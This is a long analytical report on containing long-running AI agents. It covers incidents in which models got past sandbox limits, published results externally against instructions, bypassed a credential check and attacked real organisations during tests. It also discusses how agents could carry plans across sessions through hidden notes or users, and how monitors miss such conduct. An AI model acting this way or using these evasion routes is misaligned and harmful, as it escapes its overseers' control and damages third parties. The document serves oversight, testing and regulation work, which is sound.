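OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one test, it got past the limits on external access after about an hour and published a result on a public site, although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it. In another case, the model got past a credential check through a sequence of steps that could each have looked acceptable alone,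 and it explained to the user what it was doing.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models did this worse on long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
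- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, the period was short, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

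OpenAI dealt with persistence by supervising long runs more closely rather than giving them up. A forty-minute cap might have prevented the unwanted publication, but it would also have ruled out most of the work the model was meant to do. The monitor has a weakness too, since it leaves the decision to a user who probably wants the work finished. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which should help users take the remaining ones seriously.

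Later models may need less restraint. OpenAI reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, a test of a few hundred runs could easily miss behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

### How small chances add up

Such rare behaviour matters more when an agent makes many attempts. If each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

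1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the barrier, the chance of at least one success is about 1% over ten attempts and about 63% over a thousand. An agent that keeps trying is therefore much more likely to get through than one that gives up after one refusal. To keep the total chance below 5%, the company would have to stop the agent after about fifty attempts.

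Shorter sessions don't change this by themselves. A hundred sessions of ten attempts each still add up to a thousand attempts, so the company needs to keep a running count across sessions, especially of blocked actions. An agent rewriting a simulator should rarely hit a barrier, so the company could call an engineer after the fifth blocked action without interrupting much honest work. This catches only attempts the barrier detects.

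Real attempts are rarely independent. The 0.1% might be the chance that a barrier has a certain flaw. If the flaw isn't there, a thousand attempts to exploit it will all fail, so the total chance of success stays at 0.1%. Similarly, in METR's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeating an attempt often made no difference.

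An agent that learns from its failures is more dangerous than the formula suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that its first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, its second 0.2%, its third 0.3%, and so on. After fifty attempts, the total chance of success is about 73%, compared with 5% if every attempt had a 0.1% chance. If the company wipes the agent's memory after every ten attempts, the total falls to about 24%, and if it wipes the memory after every attempt, the total falls to 5%. Removing memory can therefore help even when the number of attempts stays the same.

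### One long plan in many short sessions

The main objection to all these limits is that an agent can still carry out one long plan over a series of short sessions. It can leave itself a note, hide its intentions in a file that looks like part of the work, or ask the user to pass on a message.

The agent may not even need a message to carry a plan over to a fresh copy of the model. The new copy has the same parameters, so if it finds the same half-finished files, it may think of the same next step. A chess player who takes over someone else's game can often see what attack the first player was preparing. Training with a short optimisation horizon might make the model less likely to form such a plan, but the model would still be able to recognise and continue one.

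The usual reply is to give every session clean storage, a fresh instance of the model and no workspace shared with earlier sessions. The company could do this by dividing the old simulator into 40 parts. An engineer specifies the inputs and outputs each part must have. Each session receives one part with its specification and produces a new version. An ordinary program strips the comments from the new version, tests it and stores it where later sessions can't read it.

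If the company needs to tell the agent how the whole project is going, it can use a form instead of free notes. Marking each of the 40 parts as finished, failed or not started takes at most

40 × log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 63 bits.

A 3,000-character page of notes, at 8 bits per character, takes 24,000 bits, which is plenty of room for a plan. The company can restrict the form further by having the test program fill it in, so that the agent doesn't choose the contents.

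Very short sessions can more than double the running time, even when the work divides neatly, because the agent has to start afresh in each one. Suppose it needs 12 minutes at the start of each session to understand its part of the code, on top of the five hours of useful work. With one-hour sessions, it needs seven sessions and about six and a half hours in total. With twenty-minute sessions, only 8 minutes of each are useful, so it needs 38 sessions and more than twelve and a half hours.

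Much long work is hard to split into separate sessions. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent with no record of earlier sessions might never finish such a task, but keeping a record could also let the agent carry a plan from one session to the next. The reply to the objection is therefore weak for this kind of work, and the company has to choose between giving the task to an engineer and letting the agent keep its notes under close supervision.

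Resets can also erase a useful restriction. If an engineer tells the agent halfway through a session to leave one machine alone, that rule is lost at the next reset unless someone adds it to the standing instructions. But repeating the standing instructions at the start of every session should help with the forgetting that OpenAI observed on long runs.

The user is the hardest channel to close. An agent might end a session by asking the engineer to paste a paragraph into the next one, and a helpful engineer will probably do it. The company can require engineers to describe each new task in their own words, or give the next session to a different engineer. Neither precaution closes the channel completely, because people remember what the agent suggested and may repeat it without realising.

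The monitor should keep the history that the agent loses. If it stores every session's logs somewhere the agent can't read them, a reviewer can look for a plan that no single session would reveal. For example, if five sessions each ask for slightly wider permissions, each request might seem reasonable on its own, and the pattern might only become clear when someone reads the logs in order.

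## Enforcing the separation through organisations and law

Every boundary in the data centre depends on people who could remove it. An engineer in a hurry can give the search program a key to the raw logs, and a manager with a deadline can switch off an agent's spending cap for the weekend. Separation of duties makes this harder by dividing a risky job so that no one can complete it alone. In a bank, for example, the clerk who enters a large payment can't also release it.

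### Dividing the work inside a company

The scheduling company could divide control as follows:

| Team | What it controls | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw logs, the log-stripping script, the evaluator | Run the search or install rules |
| Search | The search program, its problem statement and its budget | Open raw logs, change the evaluator or install rules |
| Operations | Installing and removing scheduling rules | Change the search or its scores |
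| Security | Accounts, network rules and activity records | Approve its own changes |

Giving a program more access, time or tools should require approval from both the team that wants them and the team that controls them. One person should be able to take access away, so that an engineer who sees something alarming at night can act without waiting for a colleague.

Two approvals help less if the approvers influence each other. Suppose each approver lets through one bad request in ten. If they judge independently, one bad request in a hundred gets past both. If the second approver simply copies the first half of the time, the share is

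0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055,

or about one in eighteen. The company can discourage copying by hiding each answer until both people have given theirs.

Some exceptions are unavoidable, as when a search engineer needs the raw logs to trace a fault. If the company grants two exceptions a month and nobody cancels them, 48 are open after two years, compared with about one at any time if each expires after fourteen days. If people keep renewing an exception, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

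Finally, the company needs an inspector who doesn't work for any of these teams. The inspector should start from the machines' records of changes and check that each change had two approvals, because starting from the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved. A practical test is also worth more than a written policy, so the inspector can ask a search engineer to try to open a customer's file and watch what happens.

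Large AI developers already use some of these measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), includes multi-person approval for access to unreleased models' parameters, sandboxes that restrict egress by default, and outside audits. Material changes to the framework go before two boards, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. Control over such changes is important because someone who can rewrite the rules can remove a restriction without violating it.

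Authority over releases is less separate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and company leaders, who are also responsible for the company's revenue, accept or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions.

### What enforcement cost OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its separation in August 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume.

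OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for work that runs code written by a model. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself open a path to the internet. It also removed vulnerable services shared by several workloads and cut back permanent permissions for staff and programs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended similar limits on sharing and permissions in 1975, which they called least common mechanism and least privilege.

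The costs took several forms:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.
- Monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing spent on running models. For every $1 million of monitored work, the company pays about $200,000 more.
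- Investigating the incident probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, according to experts cited by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The total cost is unknown.
- Users of the new model, Astra, may find that the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that run for a long time.

The 20% covers only monitoring. OpenAI has given no figure for the engineering work or the delays, which may have cost more. A company that builds its separation before an incident should avoid some of that expense, because it won't have to interrupt projects already under way to move them.

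OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This is a good rule because nobody has to prove that the breach is real before the work is paused. But an agent working at eight times human speed could do a full day's human work in that hour.

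Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to safeguards during development for any model with critical capabilities, so a written rule did influence the company's actions. OpenAI also decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough to resume work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some work, but neither was stopping.

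### Banning long-term planning agents

Several researchers think developers shouldn't make such decisions alone. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) contains the most far-reaching proposal. Its lead author, Michael Cohen, also designed the boxed myopic agent BoMAI, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Cohen and colleagues start with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward. The people running the agent can withhold reward, so if it becomes able to remove them from the process, it can secure more reward by doing so. Until then, it gains by deceiving them. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive.

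Testing can't settle whether a particular agent would act on the incentive. Giving the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous because it might take it. A fake chance works only if the agent doesn't recognise it as fake, and a sufficiently capable agent that does will behave well until its release. In a podcast interview with Kraus, Cohen added that developers would learn nothing about agents that can recognise the tests from years of successful tests on weaker agents.

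The paper therefore concludes that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Cohen and colleagues propose that governments control the resources needed to build them and make reporting mandatory. Cohen told Kraus that governments should relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

The argument is strong for an agent that is both capable of escape and able to recognise every test. It doesn't show where that point lies, and a ban needs a boundary that a court can apply. The proposal defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Three parts of this definition are hard to apply:

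- "Long" has no number attached. An agent that works for a week might or might not qualify.
- "Designed to" fits a system trained on long-range rewards, but a developer could train a model only to predict text and let customers build the planner around it.
- "Sufficiently capable" needs a measure. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the training resources needed to produce them. He calls training compute a crude measure.

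A MONA agent would be a hard case for the ban. Its training rewards one step at a time, which suggests that the ban doesn't cover it, but its overseer approves steps for their long-term usefulness, which suggests that the ban does. The developer, the regulator and the court could each read the definition differently.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects them to remain about as competent as the people they imitate. In 2024 he described chatbots as a hybrid, technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate human text. The exemption would cover fewer systems today, because developers now commonly train agents on the final results of long tasks. Cohen accepts that a ban would prohibit some harmless systems, but thinks it is too dangerous for governments to wait for a more exact boundary.

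### Limiting autonomous actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, accepts much of this argument but rejects training compute as the measure. Modern agents get much of their ability from compute they use while running, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Limits on running compute also have problems, because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, and several copies can share the work.

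Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Osogami reasons by a kind of induction that if experience shows every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, a sequence of *T* actions should carry low risk, and a regulator can allow it. A developer would file the actions the agent may take, the longest sequence allowed, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

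The attraction of this approach is that an inspector can check the limit from logs, whatever model produced the actions. The induction is weaker than it looks, though. With 100 possible actions there are

100<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup>

sequences of ten, so nobody can test more than a tiny sample of them. The danger may lie in rare sequences that a capable agent would find on purpose. Progress would also be slow. If a regulator wanted a month of evidence before adding each action, an agent would need more than eight years to get from one action to a hundred. Osogami does intend the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

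A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as one action. Developers would write the definition themselves, and they might count running a script as one action even if the script issues a thousand commands. Osogami expects that writing the definition will make developers list everything an agent may do. Doing so would be valuable, but developers would also have a reason to define actions as broadly as the regulator allows. Counting only calls that reach outside the sandbox would help, provided the regulator sets the definition for each type of agent.

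Human approval could also become a formality. If a person can restart the count by pressing a button, a hundred presses let an agent limited to 50 actions take 5,000. Anthropic's experience with permission requests suggests that many people would keep pressing. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but a counter outside the sandbox is safer. He does not resolve how to make agents stop reliably, or how to count actions when separate agents happen to work towards the same result.

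### Measuring agency inside the model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency directly, separately from intelligence. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how firmly a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking), and goal persistence (how long it pursues a goal despite obstacles).

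Their method uses probes, simple formulas that estimate a property from a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probes to find a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's age or education, and then to change it. Boddy and Joseph propose doing the same for agency. For each dimension, an operator would choose a target between −1 and 1. While the model runs, software would repeatedly change its internal activity *h* by

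*h* ← *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is a direction associated with, say, persistence, and α sets the size and sign of the change. A second probe would measure the result, and the software would adjust α until the reading matched the target. Regulators could then require tests, set lower limits for sensitive uses such as power grids, and impose a ceiling on all systems. Insurers could charge more for higher readings.

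Boddy and Joseph present no experiments and say that the approach still needs testing. If it works, it would address part of Cohen's objection to testing, because an agent that controls its behaviour may not control its internal activity as well. But a legal ceiling would also give developers a reason to train models to lower the reading, which might not reduce the persistence itself. Comparing models would also be difficult, because a reading of 0.4 must mean the same thing in different networks before a law can use it.

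The probe also measures the model rather than the whole system, so a script could restart the model after every failure without changing the reading.

| Proposal | What an inspector would check | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Training method, resources and intended use | A planner that customers assemble from permitted parts |
| Osogami | Logs of actions between human checks | Long scripts that count as one action; groups of agents |
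| Boddy and Joseph | Readings of internal activity | A restarted model; a model trained to give low readings |

Only Osogami's limit seems close to enforceable with present tools, and it restricts how long an agent acts alone, not how well it plans. Cohen and colleagues target planning ability, which is more dangerous, but can't yet say exactly which systems have it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a licence above a capability threshold and writing an action limit into each licence.

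### Controlling hazardous biological data

Data is easier to define than planning, because an official can list particular datasets. Early in 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need permission to use the small part that could most help an AI model predict or design dangerous traits in pathogens.

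Such controls would support filtering of training data by making it harder for an attacker to get the material needed to restore a filtered model's knowledge. They would work best on unpublished results, since a government can't recall files that thousands of people have already copied. They would also slow some vaccine research, because vaccine researchers use the same measurements of how a virus evades immunity.

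Existing law is a poor substitute. The US Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, but it doesn't license data about them. A memo from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, places the program among the less promising existing powers for regulating frontier AI.

### Rules in force and rules proposed

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What bears on isolation |
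|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Autonomy and access to tools can help to classify a model as a systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers assess autonomy, long-range planning and tool use, and put sandboxes around models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" includes a model evading control, or committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight |
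| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The same, plus approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The same federal powers, plus evaluators inside companies and liability for models' unintended actions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not passed | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits |
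| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers of these. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office can demand information, obtain access to general-purpose models and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for many high-risk uses, including human oversight, won't apply until 2 December 2027.

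The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign it to consider autonomy, long-range planning and tool use when assessing a model's risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act, and developers may show compliance in other ways.

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for its investigation. A developer could comply with every rule now in force and still combine search, data and planning in one system, as long as it assessed and managed the risks.

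Rules that depend on training compute may also miss important models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10<sup>26</sup>. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the EU threshold might soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

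Internal use of models is another gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, which OpenAI had not released. California's law goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

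None of the federal bills is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start only after 18 months. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, mentions efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

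The superintelligence ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar most closely resembles a ban on dangerous capabilities in form. It has the same definitional problem as Cohen and colleagues' proposal. The title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) states the main complaint, that the listed traits would cover existing systems.

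The White House accord could bring in outside inspection soonest. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could include separation of duties and time limits on exceptions, but the commitments are voluntary.

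### Why companies keep building agents

Any rule that keeps capabilities apart also has to withstand commercial pressure. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that agents are worth more than tools in any fast-moving business, because a tool gives advice and waits for a person, while an agent acts at once. Agents should also become more capable, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think will usually learn more than one that waits for instructions. Companies that prefer tools would then lose customers to companies that sell agents.

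Cohen conceded part of this to Kraus, saying that his boxed agent would be inconvenient for some applications because it can't deal with the economy quickly or often. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that competition could push companies, governments and militaries to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions.

Recent evidence mostly supports Gwern. GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its coding assistant in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). The engineer who led most of the work said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. OpenAI's choices also support Gwern's view, since it took on extra monitoring so that agents could keep using tools.

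Liability could change developers' incentives by making them pay for the harm their agents cause, as the SAFE AI draft would. It works best for moderate harms. A company with $20 billion in assets that causes $200 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst harms.

Compulsory insurance would make insurers' money available to cover damages and, more usefully, bring in their inspectors. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and there is no reliable measure of agency yet. They could still charge less when an agent has no path to the internet, or when two people must approve its access, because an inspector can verify both.

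Licensing deals with competition more directly, since a careful company loses less business if its rivals can't legally sell the riskier product. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to pause that development if necessary. A licence binds only the companies a government can regulate, so Cohen also wants treaties, or limits on other countries' access to the necessary resources.

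In some markets the pressure is weak. The data centre's customers pay for computing time, and they gain nothing if the scheduling rule comes from an agent that can also read their files. Separation can save money, as it did for EvoTrias, the program search that kept its agent away from the scoring. Gwern's argument applies much more to the company's other project, the 40-hour rewrite of its simulator, because having an engineer approve every step would use up most of the time the agent saves.

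## Testing the separation, and how it has held as models improve

Capability separation, whether voluntary or required by law, can fail without anyone noticing. For example, one mistyped network rule can connect the search program to the raw logs. A company can test for such failures in four ways: check before each run that the environment is sealed, try to draw out knowledge the model should lack, give the agent tasks longer than it is allowed to finish, and read the logs after the run. Checking the seal takes the least effort, and several failures in 2026 happened because nobody had done it properly.

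### Checking the seal

A configuration file shows only what an engineer meant to block, so the tester should run a small program inside the sandbox that tries to reach things it shouldn't, such as an outside website, the raw logs and the files of another run. If any attempt succeeds, the real run must not start. The tester should also run the program in a sandbox left open on purpose, because if it reaches nothing there, the program is broken.

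A route can pass through another machine, so checking direct connections isn't enough. The tester can list every machine the sandbox can contact, add every machine that those can contact, and carry on until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, there may be a way out. In the data centre, the raw logs will be on it, because the search program contacts the evaluator and the evaluator reads the logs. The company can't cut that connection without losing the evaluator, but it can check that the evaluator sends back only scores.

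Settings change, so one check at the start of a project doesn't last. If there is a 0.1% chance each working day that someone's change opens the sandbox, the chance that it opens at some point in a year of 250 working days is

1 − 0.999<sup>250</sup> ≈ 22%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They should verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the access keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The model being tested should also look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out, and it should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally with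 a second sandbox around the first.

The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look beyond their permitted area when they can't complete it. The prompt should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, but the factual statement would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as imaginary.

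### Drawing out missing knowledge

If a developer has filtered a subject out of a model's training, the tester should still try hard to find knowledge of it in the model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing bodies, includes experiments in capability elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give, in its guidance for outside evaluators. A single plain question is a poor way to do that, so the tester can rephrase the question, allow many attempts and let the model reason at length. Fine-tuning is a stronger method. If fine-tuning on unrelated text brings the knowledge back, as it did with O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models, the developer had only suppressed it.

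Small tests can't confirm that knowledge is missing. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing will score above 30% about one time in twenty. A tester needs roughly 1,800 questions to distinguish a model that is guessing, with 25% accuracy, from one whose true accuracy is 28%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the difference.

The data-centre company can test for leaks of private data more precisely by adding an invented customer to the raw logs, with a name made of twelve random letters. There are 26<sup>12</sup>, or about 10<sup>17</sup>, such names, so if this one turns up in the search program's prompts, files or output, it has leaked. Not finding the name is weaker evidence of separation, because the program may still be able to recognise real customers from the timing of their jobs.

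### Setting tasks beyond the limit

The company should test its agent once with the time limits in force and once with them lifted. Suppose the agent may run for an hour, in which it can do about eight hours of human work, and the tester sets tasks that would take an engineer 40 hours. With the limit in force, the agent should fail. If it finishes a task, either the task was easier than the tester thought or the agent carried work over from one session to the next, and the company needs to find out which.

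Testers can find out how much depends on the limit by lifting it in a well-sealed sandbox. If the agent still can't finish the tasks, the company has some margin should the limit fail. If it finishes most of them, the limit is the only thing preventing it from doing such work in production. To be 95% confident that the agent completes fewer than one in ten, testers need 29 failures and no successes. Writing 29 tasks of that length is a lot of work, and METR has had trouble finding enough long tasks for its own measurements.

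At least one task should be impossible to complete within the rules, to see whether the agent stops. Anthropic has added such a test since the incidents described below.

### Reading the logs afterwards

A review after the run can find failures that the other tests missed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, built an AI tool to search its past evaluation transcripts and found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on programming and cybersecurity tests. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the tests.

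A log review that finds no breaches means little unless the company knows how often reviewers miss them. The company can measure this by planting fake breaches in the logs. If reviewers find all 60 planted breaches, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of breaches like those. Reviewers may still miss kinds of breaches that nobody thought to plant.

Logs should also come from more than one source. An agent's transcript contains the agent's own explanation of what it did, while the network equipment records where the data went.

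### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind published by then. After OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

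In each case, Claude had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's machines. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. The models therefore didn't break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying so.

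In four of the six runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The methods were basic. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live, or reading the logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

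In September, Anthropic reported that the first review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. That brought the total to seven runs and meant that an environment had been open for about six months before anyone discovered the problem. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

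This is fairly reassuring, but finding four out of four is weak evidence about how much the search misses. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the wider search.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and strengthened the signs that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself in the original incident but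 usually continued when researchers restarted it. Designers therefore shouldn't count on a model to notice that a barrier is missing and stop.

The same report tests which monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Anthropic's new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A simple program that counts connections to outside addresses is a useful addition because the model's reasoning can't affect the count.

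Since July, Anthropic has made several changes besides its new rules for partners:

- A live monitor blocks aggressive attempts to probe the sandbox, as well as unexpected internet access, before the action runs. It then ends the task and alerts a person.
- The riskiest internal cybersecurity sandboxes have stronger isolation.
- METR is investigating the incidents independently. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that its researchers had received the same level of access as employees.

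Anthropic's computing clusters also block outgoing traffic by default. This change came from a security effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light, but that effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. A later scan of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's own sandbox. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to harm outside.

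### What a failure rate measures

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The fourth incident does not count toward this rate because its transcripts were not among the 141,006.

The figure doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, because internet access may have been properly blocked in many of those runs. If access was open in only 1,000 of them (an invented number), the rate among those is six in 1,000, or one in 167.

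A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much this matters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. That is nearly two thousand times Anthropic's rate. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

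The two rates, however, measure different things. Anthropic counted runs that broke into real systems. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, from ComplexDiscovery, reports that AISI's agents were unsuccessful, AISI found no resulting harm, and no model escaped its sandbox. The instructions also mattered. OpenAI (2026) notes that AISI's prompt listed which systems the agents could attack but did not explain what they could use the internet for.

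When a test finds no failures at all, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is why confirming a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

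Runs that share a configuration are not independent. Suppose the company's 3,000 clean runs came from 30 separately built sandboxes, with 100 runs in each. For accidents that vary from run to run, the limit is one in 1,000. But a wrong network rule affects every run in its sandbox, so for that kind of fault the company has only 30 observations, and up to about one sandbox in ten could be faulty. If all 3,000 runs used the same sandbox, the company would learn almost nothing about the next sandbox it builds.

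Anthropic's six runs came from only three evaluations. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also operated the environments behind an incident at Meta and the one OpenAI reported in August. In OpenAI's case, too, a fictional target happened to share a real name. The incidents at the three developers may largely be one failure at a shared supplier, and when several barriers depend on the same supplier, they can be little better than one.

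Changing the software around the model can also alter the rate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in one test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. So a limit calculated from clean runs applies only to the model and setting tested, and the count has to start again when either changes.

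### Recombination

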